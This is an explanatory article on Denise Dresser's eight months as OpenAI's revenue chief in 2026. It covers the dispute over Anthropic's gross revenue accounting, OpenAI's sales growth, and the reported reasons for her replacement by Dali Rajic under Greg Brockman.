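| Left after computing cost | $60 | $35 |
| Cloud provider's share, as an expense | $25 | Already deducted |
| Left after both | $35 | $35 |

The developer ends up with $35 either way, but the gross method makes the business look larger. It can also make the profit margin before sales and marketing costs look higher. Anthropic records the cloud providers' share as one of those costs, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In the example, 60% of revenue remains after computing costs under the gross method, compared with 47% under the net method.

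Reporting gross revenue can also make growth look faster. For example, suppose a company sells $100 directly and $100 through a cloud provider that keeps 25%. If its cloud sales rise to $300 the next year and its direct sales stay the same, gross revenue doubles from $200 to $400, while net revenue rises 86%, from $175 to $325.

This matters to investors who judge a young company by its revenue because it has little or no profit. They valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, which is almost 13 times a run rate of $30 billion but more than 17 times a run rate of $22 billion.

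### Principal or agent

Under the American accounting standard for revenue, the method a company must use depends on whether it is the principal in the sale or an agent. A principal controls the product or service before the customer receives it, and reports the full price as revenue. An agent arranges for someone else to supply it, and reports only its fee. For example, a shop that buys shoes and resells them is a principal, while a website that takes a hotel booking for a commission is usually an agent, because the hotel supplies the room.

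The standard lists three signs that a company has control:

- It is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer was promised.
- It bears the risk of being left with unsold stock.
- It sets the price.

These are aids to judgement, and a company doesn't need all three. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter *The Dig*, emphasizes who controls the client relationship and who is ultimately responsible for delivering the product, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

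Selling an AI model through a cloud provider is a harder case than selling shoes. The developer made the model, and the customer chose it by name. If the developer also sets the price and is responsible for fixing failures, it has a good claim to be the principal. But the cloud provider may run the model in its own data centres, bill the customer and handle support. If it also sets the price and takes responsibility for the service, it looks more like the principal. In that case, the developer's customer is the cloud provider, and the developer's revenue is what the provider pays it.

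Unsold stock is of little help here because no one stockpiles AI answers. The nearest equivalent is computing capacity paid for in advance, which both the developer and the cloud provider may have.

Axios reported that Anthropic considers itself the principal in these transactions and that OpenAI sees net revenue as more accurate. According to Futurum Group, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, and counts only about 20 cents of each dollar the customer pays. Futurum considers both companies' methods permissible under American rules. They could both be right, because their contracts are different. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's technology and sells the models under its own brand, as the Azure OpenAI Service. Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic could leave Anthropic with more control.

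That would make Anthropic's accounting legitimate, but it would not make the two run rates comparable. Dresser put Anthropic's figure on OpenAI's basis, but OpenAI's figure could just as well be put on Anthropic's. At 20 cents on the dollar, each $1 billion that OpenAI reports from Microsoft's sales represents $5 billion of customer spending. If $1.5 billion of OpenAI's $24 billion came from such sales, its gross run rate would have been $30 billion, the same as Anthropic's. The real amount from Microsoft's sales could have been higher or lower, but the memo's comparison did not count those sales at full price.

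### Testing the $8 billion

Dresser's figure also has to fit the size of Anthropic's business. If the whole $8 billion was the cloud providers' share, the sales needed to produce it depend on how large a cut they took. Dividing $8 billion by the percentage gives:

| Share kept by cloud providers | Cloud sales needed | As a proportion of the $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $32 billion | 107% |
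| 30% | $26.7 billion | 89% |
| 40% | $20 billion | 67% |
| 50% | $16 billion | 53% |

A 25% share is impossible, since Anthropic would have needed more cloud sales than it had revenue.

A 30% share is very unlikely. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that paid according to how much they used. Applied to the run rate, that is $24 billion, less than the $26.7 billion that a 30% share would require. Even if all $24 billion had come through the cloud providers, they would have had to keep a third of the price to account for the $8 billion. Anthropic certainly sold some usage through its own API, so the average share had to be well above a third. With a 50% share, two-thirds of the usage revenue would have come through the cloud providers, which is high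 but believable.

This assumes the mix of sales in early April was close to the half-year average. Some subscriptions may also have gone through cloud providers, which would lower the required share a little. Even so, Dresser's number is right only if cloud providers took a large cut of a large part of Anthropic's sales.

### Anthropic's reply and the IPO filing

Anthropic did not respond when CNBC asked about the memo and had no immediate comment for Axios. Its position, as Axios reported in September, is that it is the principal and so counts the full price as revenue.

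Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its IPO filing, made the company's accounts public on 26 October and provides a way to check the $30 billion figure. It reports revenue of $4.731 billion in the first quarter and $11.555 billion in the second. If revenue grew at a steady percentage rate, its pace at the start of April was close to the geometric mean of the two quarters (the square root of their product), which is $7.4 billion a quarter, or $29.6 billion a year. Allowing for growth within each quarter lowers the estimate to about $28.6 billion.

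The run rate that Anthropic disclosed in April agrees well with the revenue it later reported to the regulator. If its accounts had used a stricter method than its press statements, the estimate should have been closer to $22 billion. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't inflate its headline figure beyond what its formal accounts would support. But both numbers could include the cloud providers' share, so the comparison doesn't show whether gross accounting was the right treatment.

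The expenses in the filing give a rough idea of how large the cloud providers' share could have been. Rijo reported that in the second quarter, computing and infrastructure took 48% of revenue, or about $5.5 billion, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million. Everything else therefore cost about $5 billion. Stock-based pay was $2.2 billion over the half-year. If half of that fell in the second quarter, about $3.9 billion remains for salaries, marketing, offices and the cloud providers' share.

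By Dresser's account, $8 billion of every $30 billion, or 27%, belonged to the cloud providers. For the second quarter that would be $3.1 billion, leaving roughly $850 million for all other costs. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so this works out to $160,000 per employee for the three months, which could cover salaries with some left for marketing and other expenses.

Her figure is therefore possible, though towards the top of the range. On these numbers, the maximum would be about 34% of revenue, or $10 billion of the April run rate, if Anthropic had paid no salaries. It would be higher if Anthropic counted some of the providers' share as a computing cost.

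The same sum makes gross accounting look likely. If none of the $3.9 billion went to cloud providers, Anthropic would have spent around $740,000 per employee in one quarter on things other than computing and shares. Large legal bills or data purchases could explain part of that, but a big payment to the companies that sell its models is a simpler explanation and fits what Axios and Futurum Group reported.

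The first page of the prospectus carries the standard warning that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgement on its accuracy or adequacy, so publishing the accounts does not mean the method has official approval. The commission's staff can question how a company treats revenue when they review a filing, and Futurum Group expected them to look closely at this one.

Judging by the filing, Dresser had a fair point about comparing the two companies but a weak one about Anthropic's honesty. An adjustment of several billion dollars is plausible, and anyone comparing $30 billion with $24 billion in April needed to know about it. But "inflated" suggests that Anthropic had broken the rules or misled people, which is harder to believe because its run rate agrees with its accounts.

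OpenAI would have to answer the same accounting question about its own sales through Amazon. If it controls the service that customers buy on Bedrock, the standard requires it to report the full price as revenue, as Anthropic does.

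## Wider duties and sales results, April to July 2026

Dresser's job had just become much bigger when she sent the memo. On 3 April Fidji Simo told staff that she was taking several weeks of medical leave and announced a reshuffle. Brad Lightcap, Dresser's boss since December, stepped down as chief operating officer to work on special projects for Altman. Axios, which saw Simo's note, reported in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) that Dresser took on most of Lightcap's responsibilities and remained chief revenue officer.

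Dresser shared oversight of business and operations with Friar and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kwon also took charge of OpenAI's work with governments, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, took over the product teams. Lightcap kept one important part of sales to businesses, a planned joint venture with private equity firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026).

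It is hard to tell how much work this added. Fortune (2026) reported that Lightcap had set up OpenAI's first finance, legal, personnel, security, sales and partnership teams. By 2026, however, other executives ran some of them. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* later described Dresser as filling in for both Lightcap and Simo. That overstates how much she covered for Simo, since Brockman took over the product half of Simo's job.

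The arrangement lasted three months. According to The Decoder, Brockman's temporary control of product strategy became official in May, and Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT, moved to the enterprise division. Simo gave up her post in July, and Brockman took over the product business, according to PYMNTS's *Greg Brockman Takes Over OpenAI Product Business After Fidji Simo’s Departure* (2026). He also took over the revenue organisation in early July, according to Forlini's *Who is Dali Rajic, OpenAI’s new chief revenue officer?* (2026). Dresser therefore worked under him for about six weeks before OpenAI announced her exit.

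Brockman was new to this side of the company. He told reporters in July that he had focused the year before on computing power and building models, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that by August Brockman was meeting more customers and teams than ever.

### The organisation Dresser ran

Forlini reported that about 1,200 people worked in the commercial organisation. OpenAI had roughly 4,500 employees in July, according to The Information's organisation chart, so more than a quarter of the company worked for Dresser.

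A former employee told Forlini that Dresser pushed hard for organisational change, including trying to set up reliable, detailed reporting. Sales teams usually do this by recording each possible deal's likely value, stage and expected closing date, which managers use to forecast the quarter. Usage-based pricing makes forecasting harder, because a signed contract doesn't settle how much the customer will spend. The fact that she had to push for such records suggests that OpenAI's sales had grown faster than its ability to track them.

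Dresser also did a lot of the selling. One source described her to Forlini as "always on the road" and "almost like the most senior salesperson", and the former employee recalled long calls to a colleague late on weekend nights. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, Dresser (2026) wrote that she had met hundreds of customers in her first 90 days. Even 200 would be more than two a day, including weekends, though she presumably met some of them at group events. Large customers often want to meet a senior executive before they sign, so the travel made sense, but it left her less time to run a department of 1,200.

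Dresser was also the main presenter at OpenAI's event on enterprise AI, where she interviewed Altman on stage, and she often spoke to reporters about how companies used OpenAI's products.

Kaylin Voss, who had worked with Dresser at Salesforce, joined around March to run sales in the Americas and resigned soon after Dresser's exit. Voss told Fortune in July that her team divided customers by industry, such as telecommunications, retail, consumer goods and manufacturing. A salesperson who has helped one retailer forecast its stock can take the same idea to the next, and already knows the likely objections. The team also focused on cybersecurity, on getting customers' staff to use what their employers had bought, and on showing the return on that spending.

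During these months, OpenAI hired other senior people for business sales and marketing, including Colin Fleming, who was marketing chief at the software company ServiceNow, and the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*). Fleming had earlier spent 13 years at Salesforce.

Current and former employees told Forlini that the constant change of the past few years had been exhausting to keep up with. So the problem began before Dresser joined, but her own changes added to it, as did two changes of leadership above her between April and July. OpenAI said its leadership turnover was similar to that of other fast-growing companies.

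### New terms with Microsoft and sales through Amazon

On 27 April Microsoft gave up the exclusive rights that Dresser had complained about. Under the other terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but other companies can now license it too. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

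The end of Microsoft's payments makes OpenAI's sales results harder to interpret. OpenAI had counted as revenue about 20 cents of each dollar that customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models. If those were the payments that stopped, OpenAI lost some revenue in the second quarter even without a drop in use of its models.

Dresser called the new agreement "a big milestone" on LinkedIn, according to W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*. It was good news for her sales team, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who had negotiated it.

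The next day, OpenAI's models became available on Amazon Bedrock to a limited group of customers. OpenAI also offered Codex there, along with Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for building agents that keep track of a job over many steps (OpenAI, 2026). This service appears to be the stateful product the two companies had promised in February. Dresser told reporters at the launch that using OpenAI's models on AWS was now "as easy as a click of a button", according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS brings OpenAI’s AI models and Codex programming assistant to its cloud* (2026).

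Large companies often promise AWS a minimum amount of spending over several years in return for a discount. Eligible customers could count their use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, towards that minimum. A company that had promised more than it needed could try Codex with money it was going to spend anyway, so salespeople didn't have to ask for a new budget.

General sales began on 1 June, when AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) announced that prices would match OpenAI's own. That left Dresser's team only one month of the second quarter when any AWS customer could buy. The announcements gave no sales figures. Ethan Simmons, head of PTP, which helps businesses buy and install technology, told Haranas in June that there was "a lot of excitement" about buying OpenAI's models through AWS. But PTP had not yet looked at OpenAI itself as a partner.

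### A company to install AI

On 11 May OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company, a services business that helps customers put AI into use. OpenAI owns a majority of it and controls it. OpenAI (2026) announced more than $4 billion of initial investment and 19 partners. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, which also includes other investment firms and several consultancies.

A typical job starts with a study of where AI would be most valuable to the customer. The customer's managers then help choose a few processes to work on, and forward-deployed engineers join them to build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data and software. To get started quickly, OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 such engineers and specialists. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would bring the total to hundreds, according to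 Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic was building a similar business for mid-sized companies.

The Deployment Company's ownership helps OpenAI's sales. OpenAI's partners in the venture oversee more than 2,000 businesses, each a possible customer whose owner benefits if the venture does well. The bank BBVA is both a founding partner and an OpenAI customer. Customers with such ties are easier to win, so their purchases are weaker evidence that OpenAI has the better product.

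This business seems to have come from the private equity project that Lightcap kept in April, and OpenAI set it up as a standalone unit, so it should not be credited to Dresser. It probably also had little effect on revenue by July, because the Tomoro purchase still needed regulatory approval in May and OpenAI expected it to take months.

### The July figures

OpenAI's revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Friar told employees on 29 July that July's annualized recurring revenue had already exceeded the total for the second quarter.

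Friar probably meant that OpenAI had added more to its run rate in July than in the whole second quarter. Taken literally, her statement would be unremarkable, since a year's revenue at the current rate should easily exceed three months' revenue. Other figures roughly support the first reading. In late August Parekh relayed a Financial Times report that the run rate had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, to over $40 billion, which puts it at about $30 billion in June. Friar later told shareholders that it rose 20% in July, which would be an increase of about $6 billion, to $36 billion. The run rate had been about $24 billion in early April, so it also grew by around $6 billion in the second quarter.

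Sacra instead dates the $40 billion run rate to July. June's run rate would then have been about $33 billion, which is hard to reconcile with revenue of only $6.7 billion for the quarter.

Business customers accounted for most of the July increase. Their run rate rose 32% from June, Axios reported, citing the New York Times' DealBook. Friar repeated both percentages at a Goldman Sachs conference, according to 杨's *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*.

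The two percentages also imply a figure for consumers. Suppose that OpenAI's run rate in June was $100, half of it from businesses. A 32% rise takes the business half from $50 to $66. If the total rose exactly 20%, to $120, consumers must account for the other $54. Consumer revenue therefore rose 8%. The result depends on the share that businesses had in June:

| Business share in June | Consumer growth in July | Business share in July |
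|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 44% |
| 45% | 10% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 8% | 55% |

Rounding matters because, with an even split in June, each extra percentage point of total growth adds two points to consumer growth. A total rise of 22% would mean that consumer revenue rose 12%.

凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) instead reports that consumer revenue rose 20%. With an even split between consumer and business revenue, the total would have risen 26%. The consumer figure is probably a misreading of the CNBC report the article relies on, because The Next Web and 杨 both give 20% as the growth in OpenAI's total revenue.

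### When businesses passed consumers

Reports from the same week in August differ on whether OpenAI was earning more from businesses than from consumers. In its story on Dresser's exit, announced on 13 August, Axios wrote that OpenAI expected businesses to provide 50% of its revenue by the end of the year. The Next Web reported that Friar told shareholders on 14 August that business revenue had already passed consumer revenue. Axios was most likely repeating the January forecast, which OpenAI had not yet publicly replaced.

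*OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026), a November report on a talk by Brockman, dated the crossing to the third quarter, which began on 1 July. Together with Friar's statement, this puts the crossing between 1 July and 14 August.

The growth figures fit those dates. According to Sacra, the business run rate rose 50% between the end of June and mid-August, while the total run rate rose 35%. The business share therefore grew by a factor of about 1.11 (1.5/1.35). To be above 50% in mid-August, it must have been above 45% in June, and if Brockman was right, it was below 50% then. It most likely passed 50% in July, because any June share above about 45.5% would have done so that month.

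In rough terms, business revenue under Dresser rose from an annual rate of about $8 billion at the end of 2025 to between $13.5 billion and $15 billion in June, growing 9% to 11% a month on average. It grew 32% in July alone and had reached at least $20 billion by mid-August, more than four months ahead of Friar's forecast. The sharpest growth came in July, the last full month before OpenAI announced Dresser's exit.

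### One million customers, then two million

OpenAI said on 13 August that its products reached more than two million businesses, "twice as many as a year ago". Its count of one million in November 2025 included only paying organisations. OpenAI did not define the newer figure in its August announcement, and it may include businesses that pay nothing.

The dates raise another doubt. OpenAI announced its millionth paying customer in November 2025, so it probably had fewer than a million that August, and two million in August 2026 would be more than double. The difference may only be rounding, but OpenAI may also have started to count more loosely. In May 2026, when it launched the Deployment Company, it still wrote that "more than one million businesses" had adopted its products over several years. Either that number was old or the count rose very quickly in three months.

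Seats are counted separately from business customers. OpenAI had five million seats in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025), before it announced its millionth business customer.

If both customer counts use the same definition, the number of customers doubled while average spending per customer rose from about $8,000 a year to $10,000. Axios reported that big enterprises drove most of July's increase, so the rise was uneven.

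### How much of the growth was Dresser's doing

At the meeting on 29 July, Friar and Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, credited the July results to OpenAI's products, naming the GPT-5.6 models, Codex, and ChatGPT Work, an agent for office work. Taylor admitted that OpenAI had been catching up in coding and described customers who "went deep on Claude Code, ended up with a very high bill" and looked for an alternative. GPT-5.6 cost much less than Anthropic's best model, Fable 5. Friar told shareholders that businesses had turned from using as much AI as possible to watching what they got for their money, and pointed to OpenAI's recent price cuts.

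The timing supports this explanation. A cheaper and better model can change what customers buy within days, especially when they pay by usage, but a sales force of 1,200 doesn't become three times as effective in a month. The earlier surge in use of OpenAI's models is also weak evidence of Dresser's effect, because she had only just arrived when it began. Fortune (2026) described an OpenAI chart on which business customers' use was almost flat through much of the preceding period and then turned sharply upwards in January 2026.

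The whole market was also growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% from the first quarter to the second, eight times OpenAI's percentage growth. Anthropic counts cloud sales at full price, and OpenAI's total includes its slower consumer business, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the difference is too large for accounting to explain, and it means OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic for most of Dresser's tenure. In July, however, OpenAI's business side grew 32%, well above Anthropic's average of about 11% a month from May to August, when its run rate went from $47 billion to $65 billion.

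The best case for crediting Dresser with that increase is that it came from big enterprises, the customers she spent her time with. They seldom commit to a supplier within weeks of a new model's release, so much of the negotiation would have taken place in the spring. Companies that had already signed could increase their use when GPT-5.6 arrived, without first having to negotiate a contract. To measure her contribution, OpenAI would have to separate July's growth into contracts her team had won since December and heavier use by customers it already had.

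## The announcement of 13 August 2026 and the reasons given for it

On Tuesday 11 August 2026 Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer who was Dresser's first boss at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving to "start something new". He had joined in 2018 and spent about four years as finance chief and another four as operating chief. Forlini reported in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026) that Lightcap posted the news on X and shared it with staff the same day. He did not describe the new venture and planned to stay at OpenAI for a few more weeks.

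OpenAI announced Dresser's exit on Thursday 13 August, in a post whose headline was about Dali Rajic's appointment. The Verge's *OpenAI is losing its second executive this week* reports that Dresser told her team in a note, which she also posted on LinkedIn. She called leaving a "difficult decision" and wrote that she would go "in the coming weeks".

Brockman and Friar gave investors the July growth figures on 14 August, and Brockman defended the departures on CNBC on 17 August. Kaylin Voss, who ran sales in the Americas under Dresser, resigned about a week after the announcement. Rajic started work in the week of 24 August.

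Lightcap and Dresser had announced their departures but not yet left in the week of 11 August, although some reports say that they "left" then. OpenAI said that Dresser would spend a transition period working with the business team to support customers. Customers in the middle of a negotiation may want to keep hearing from the person they have been dealing with.

Reports also disagree about how long Dresser held the job. The Next Web's *OpenAI is not just replacing its revenue chief* put it at eight months, while The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns* put it at nine. OpenAI announced her appointment on 9 December 2025, eight months and four days before it announced the change, so eight months is the better figure for how long she had run sales by then. About eight and a half months had passed when Rajic started, which rounds to nine. If Dresser stayed until mid-September,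 she was on the staff for a little over nine months.

### What OpenAI and Dresser said publicly

OpenAI credited Dresser with building the sales team, strengthening relationships with major customers and laying "the commercial foundation that has brought our business to this point". The only reason it gave for her departure was that she would "pursue other opportunities", a phrase companies use for both resignations and dismissals.

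OpenAI came closest to explaining Dresser's exit when it distinguished between two stages of the company. Both OpenAI and Brockman described her time there as a "formative period", whereas Rajic would build what the company needed for the "next phase", in which new models would change how companies are built and run. This could mean that OpenAI thought Dresser suited the early stage and wanted someone else for the later one, but it did not say so directly or specify what she would have been unable to do.

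A spokesperson later repeated to Forlini that OpenAI had selected Rajic to lead the revenue organisation's next phase of growth, which explains the choice of Rajic but not why the job was open.

Dresser said even less about her reasons. According to Outlook Business, she wrote that working with the technology had been "nothing short of incredible" and that she was proud of how her team had "shown up for our customers and one another". She did not name a new employer or respond to Forlini's request for comment. She addressed the note to colleagues, but her customers and any future employer could also read it on LinkedIn, so it was unlikely to contain a complaint.

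Altman had not publicly said goodbye to Dresser by 17 August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). His silence is weak evidence of anything, because Dresser worked under Brockman by then and Brockman thanked her in the announcement.

### Whether leaving was Dresser's choice

The main evidence that Dresser chose to leave is her own statement, in which she wrote that she had made the decision. She also had plausible reasons to leave. Lightcap and Simo, the two executives most closely involved in her appointment, had both given up their posts, and she had been working for Brockman for only about six weeks.

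A later report in The Information, *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*, contradicts her. It says Brockman called Dresser in August with "a tough message", that her time at OpenAI was coming to an end. It also says OpenAI had seen promising growth while she was in the job. If the report is right, Brockman decided that Dresser would leave, and she at most chose how to describe her departure.

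The account comes only from The Information, but the timing supports it. OpenAI named a successor on the day it announced Dresser's exit, and he started 11 days later. Rajic was then president of a Google-owned company, and hiring someone that senior normally takes weeks of meetings and negotiation over pay. If Dresser had surprised OpenAI by resigning in early August, the company would have had less than two weeks to find Rajic and agree terms. The dates are much easier to explain if Brockman was already talking to Rajic before he called Dresser. She could also have given notice privately in July, which would fit the dates just as well but would not fit The Information's account of the call.

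Money is another reason to doubt that she simply chose to leave. Technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares that become theirs in instalments, often over four years. If those instalments are monthly and equal, someone who leaves after eight months keeps a sixth of the grant. Channel Insider's *Pre-IPO Pressure Mounts as OpenAI Sees Second Senior Exit in Single Week* (2026) reports that Kevin McCormick, the founder of an AI startup, called the departures "a huge red flag" because executives who leave before an IPO give up so much pay.

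McCormick's argument assumes that the executives chose to leave. Dresser's lost pay could instead be a sign that she did not. But companies sometimes let a departing executive keep extra shares as part of an agreement, and neither Dresser nor OpenAI has disclosed her agreement.

The two accounts could both be partly true. Executives who lose their jobs often get to announce the news in their own words, and Dresser may have had some say over when she left or whether to take another role. But her note alone is weak evidence that leaving was her idea, and the reported call and the speed of Rajic's appointment both suggest it was Brockman's.

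### A leadership team chosen by Brockman

Brockman had the authority to replace Dresser and seems to have done so. A source familiar with the decision told Forlini that Brockman decided to hire Rajic. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that Brockman had been building his own team of leaders and was promoting Joy Jiao, who had been at OpenAI since 2022, to head of life sciences.

A new boss often wants to choose his own sales chief, because he relies on that person's forecasts to decide how much to spend and will answer for the results. Dresser had been hired into a different structure by people who were no longer running it, so her position would have been uncertain under Brockman even if he had no particular complaint about her work.

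Brockman, the man in charge of sales, came close to saying this in public. He said on CNBC that different stages have different leadership teams, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* quoted him as adding, "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", and arguing that this continuity made OpenAI stronger. He was talking about the departures as a group, but he did say on the record that he expected OpenAI's leaders to change as the company did.

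Brockman gained a lot of power as other executives left, but Hayden Field, who covers AI for The Verge, said in the podcast transcript *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner* that he had no "master plan" for getting it. The largest gap opened when Simo left because of illness. When Dresser left, some of the work she had inherited from Lightcap also passed to Brockman.

Field thought Altman was more willing to give Brockman power because Brockman had been loyal to him in 2023. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that year, Brockman resigned in protest, and several people Altman had trusted voted for the dismissal. By August 2026 Brockman was effectively running OpenAI's daily operations, while Altman concentrated on research, the IPO and the company's general direction.

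Many accounts of Dresser's exit connect it to OpenAI's competition with Anthropic for business customers. This claim comes from Axios, which cited "a source familiar with the matter" as saying that Brockman hoped the new leadership team would push OpenAI past Anthropic in enterprise adoption. Axios made much the same point in its other story on the change, without citing a source.

This claim comes from an unnamed source describing Brockman's hopes, and OpenAI did not make it on the record. OpenAI did not mention Anthropic in the announcement, nor did Brockman or Rajic in the statements it included. The spokesperson's reply to Forlini was about growth and the strength of the remaining leaders, and Brockman reportedly spoke about publicity and continuity when he discussed the departures on CNBC.

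The claim is still very believable. Dresser had made beating Anthropic a central theme of her April memo, and Anthropic was the company most likely to win any large contract that OpenAI lost. But Dresser and Brockman both wanted to overtake Anthropic, so that goal alone cannot explain replacing her. Brockman must also have thought someone else would do it better or sooner.

### Dresser's performance

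Another unnamed source gave Axios a harsher explanation, calling the departures a "long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". This is the only reported statement from the time that points to poor performance, and it covered the whole group, including Simo, who was ill, and Lightcap, who had built OpenAI's first sales team and several of its other departments. It is unclear whether the source had Dresser in mind or was thinking mainly of others.

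The sales figures give this explanation little support. Business revenue had grown 32% in July and overtaken consumer revenue months ahead of Friar's forecast. Axios judged on 13 August that Dresser had "helped the company catch up to the competition".

Brockman may not have had July's figures when he started looking for someone else, though. Friar told employees about them on 29 July, only 15 days before OpenAI announced Rajic's appointment, so the search had probably already begun. The latest full quarter at that point was the second, when OpenAI's revenue grew far more slowly than Anthropic's. That growth was fairly satisfactory compared with OpenAI's own forecast, but not compared with Anthropic's growth.

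Brockman could have changed his mind after the July results but evidently did not, possibly because he did not think Dresser was responsible for them. Friar and Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, had credited the improvement to new models and products. If Brockman agreed, the good month would not have counted for much in Dresser's favour, but he also could not fairly have blamed her for the weaker months before it, when OpenAI was still catching up with Claude Code.

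OpenAI also said in the announcement that it had brought in Chad Peets and RPT Partners, a firm that recruits sales executives, to help it build a "world-class" sales organisation. The Next Web saw this as evidence of dissatisfaction, arguing that companies happy with their sales operation do not hire people to rebuild it.

This argument has some merit, but OpenAI would have needed recruiters anyway. Its business revenue had more than doubled since December, and a company growing that fast has to hire managers even if it is happy with the ones it has. The partnership suggests that OpenAI wanted a larger or different sales organisation more than it suggests that OpenAI thought Dresser had failed.

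OpenAI has not published Dresser's targets. A sales chief normally has a target for each quarter and can lose the job for missing it, even when revenue is rising quickly. No one outside the company can rule out that she fell short, but the public results make it hard to call her time there a failure.

### A different way of selling

OpenAI may have been content with Dresser's results but wanted someone who worked differently. The announcement gives some support for this. OpenAI praised Dresser for her team and customer relationships, and Rajic for running "disciplined, metrics-led revenue organizations". Brockman said Rajic would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution".

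A sales process is repeatable if a newly trained salesperson can follow it with roughly the same success as an experienced one. A company can win its first large customers through a few senior people who know the buyers and can promise them attention, but this becomes harder as the number of customers grows. A chief revenue officer who can give serious attention to five large negotiations a week can manage about 250 a year, however many salespeople she employs. Colleagues had described Dresser as almost the company's most senior salesperson, which was useful in a big negotiation but could not by itself support a business of OpenAI's size.

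OpenAI also noted that Rajic had sold to both large enterprises and technical customers. Dresser had worked mostly with large enterprises. Anthropic had built its lead among engineers, so a sales chief who already knew how to sell to them had an obvious appeal.

The contrast is less sharp than OpenAI made it sound. Dresser had tried to introduce detailed reporting, which a metrics-led organisation needs first. Voss's team had divided customers by industry so that salespeople could reuse what had worked before. Both were attempts to make selling repeatable. Perhaps Brockman thought the work was going too slowly, or wanted someone who had already done it at other companies. Eight months is a short time to reorganise a department that was also growing, taking on new products and changing bosses.

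### The planned IPO

In June, OpenAI had confidentially filed draft papers for an IPO, which lets the securities regulator review the prospectus before the public can read it. OpenAI had not set a date. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI swaps chief revenue officer amid executive departures*, put the listing in 2027, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI was considering waiting until then in the hope of a $1 trillion valuation, up from its latest of $852 billion.

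Accurate sales forecasts matter more once a company is public, because investors often sell their shares when revenue falls short of the forecast, even if it has grown. One of Rajic's former colleagues told Forlini that investors would look for predictable revenue before OpenAI's IPO. This would be a good reason to prefer an executive known for careful forecasting, and to appoint him early enough to have several quarters of results before the listing.

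A company may also have reason to make such a change before its prospectus becomes public, because the prospectus introduces its senior managers to investors. Investors would ask more questions about a revenue chief who left a month after publication than about one who had left the year before.

Field went further, saying that the IPO was "absolutely behind a ton of these changes". Field reasoned partly that a company preparing to list can make its accounts look better by cutting executive salaries, most easily by leaving vacated posts unfilled. This may apply to Lightcap, whose duties other executives had already absorbed, but it does not apply to Dresser, because OpenAI replaced her immediately and also hired a recruitment firm.

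The IPO also gave long-serving OpenAI employees a reason to go. OpenAI had recently completed a $7 billion tender offer that let employees sell some of their shares before any listing. Two former employees told Forlini that many people made about $10 million each. Lightcap, with eight years at the company, had probably made much more. Dresser had been there for only a few months and probably had much less to sell, so this is a poor explanation for her exit.

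On the other hand, losing executives publicly can harm an IPO. TechCentral.ie reported that the departures were worrying investors, and Field's sources, who study technology IPOs, said that so many in such a short time look bad. If OpenAI had cared only about how it looked to investors, it might have kept Dresser until after the listing. Replacing her in August makes more sense if Brockman thought better sales or forecasting would outweigh some bad publicity.

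OpenAI was preparing for an IPO when it hired Rajic, who seems well suited to it, so the IPO probably influenced the timing and the choice of successor. But no one at OpenAI has said publicly that it was the reason for Dresser's exit, and she might have lost her job even without it.

### Strain from repeated reorganisation

Dresser's responsibilities and the people she reported to had changed several times in eight months. Nilay Patel, who hosts The Verge's podcast, observed that OpenAI kept reassigning people, that they then left, and that one person took over their roles. Both Lightcap and Dresser fit this description.

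TechCentral.ie reported that critics and former employees blamed a company-wide "pressure cooker" culture in which OpenAI hired and dismissed people quickly. One of Forlini's sources wondered whether Rajic would still be there in 12 or 18 months or would "burn out like so many other people do at OpenAI". Dresser herself travelled constantly and had late-night calls at weekends.

It is unclear whether the reorganisations exhausted Dresser. In public she expressed only pride and gratitude, and none of the people who described her working habits to Forlini said that she wanted to stop. The Information's account of a call from Brockman also fits badly with a resignation from exhaustion. The reorganisations probably mattered because they removed the executives who had hired her and left her with a new boss who had no stake in that decision.

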